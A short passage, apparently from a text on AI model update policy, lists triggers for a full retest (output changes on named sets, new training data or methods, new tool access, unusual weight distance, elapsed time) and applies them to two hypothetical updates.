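- an output change above the limit on any named set, or a failed test for severe behavior
- a new source of training data, a new training method or a new number format
- access to new tools, or a clear shift in what users ask for
- a weight distance well outside the range of earlier updates with the same recipe
- a fixed amount of time or number of updates since the last full test

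Under these rules, the rescaling update would pass, because no output changed. If its weight distance were unusual enough to require a retest, the developer would lose some time. The doubling update would fail when tested on the four inputs, even though its weight distance was below 1 percent.
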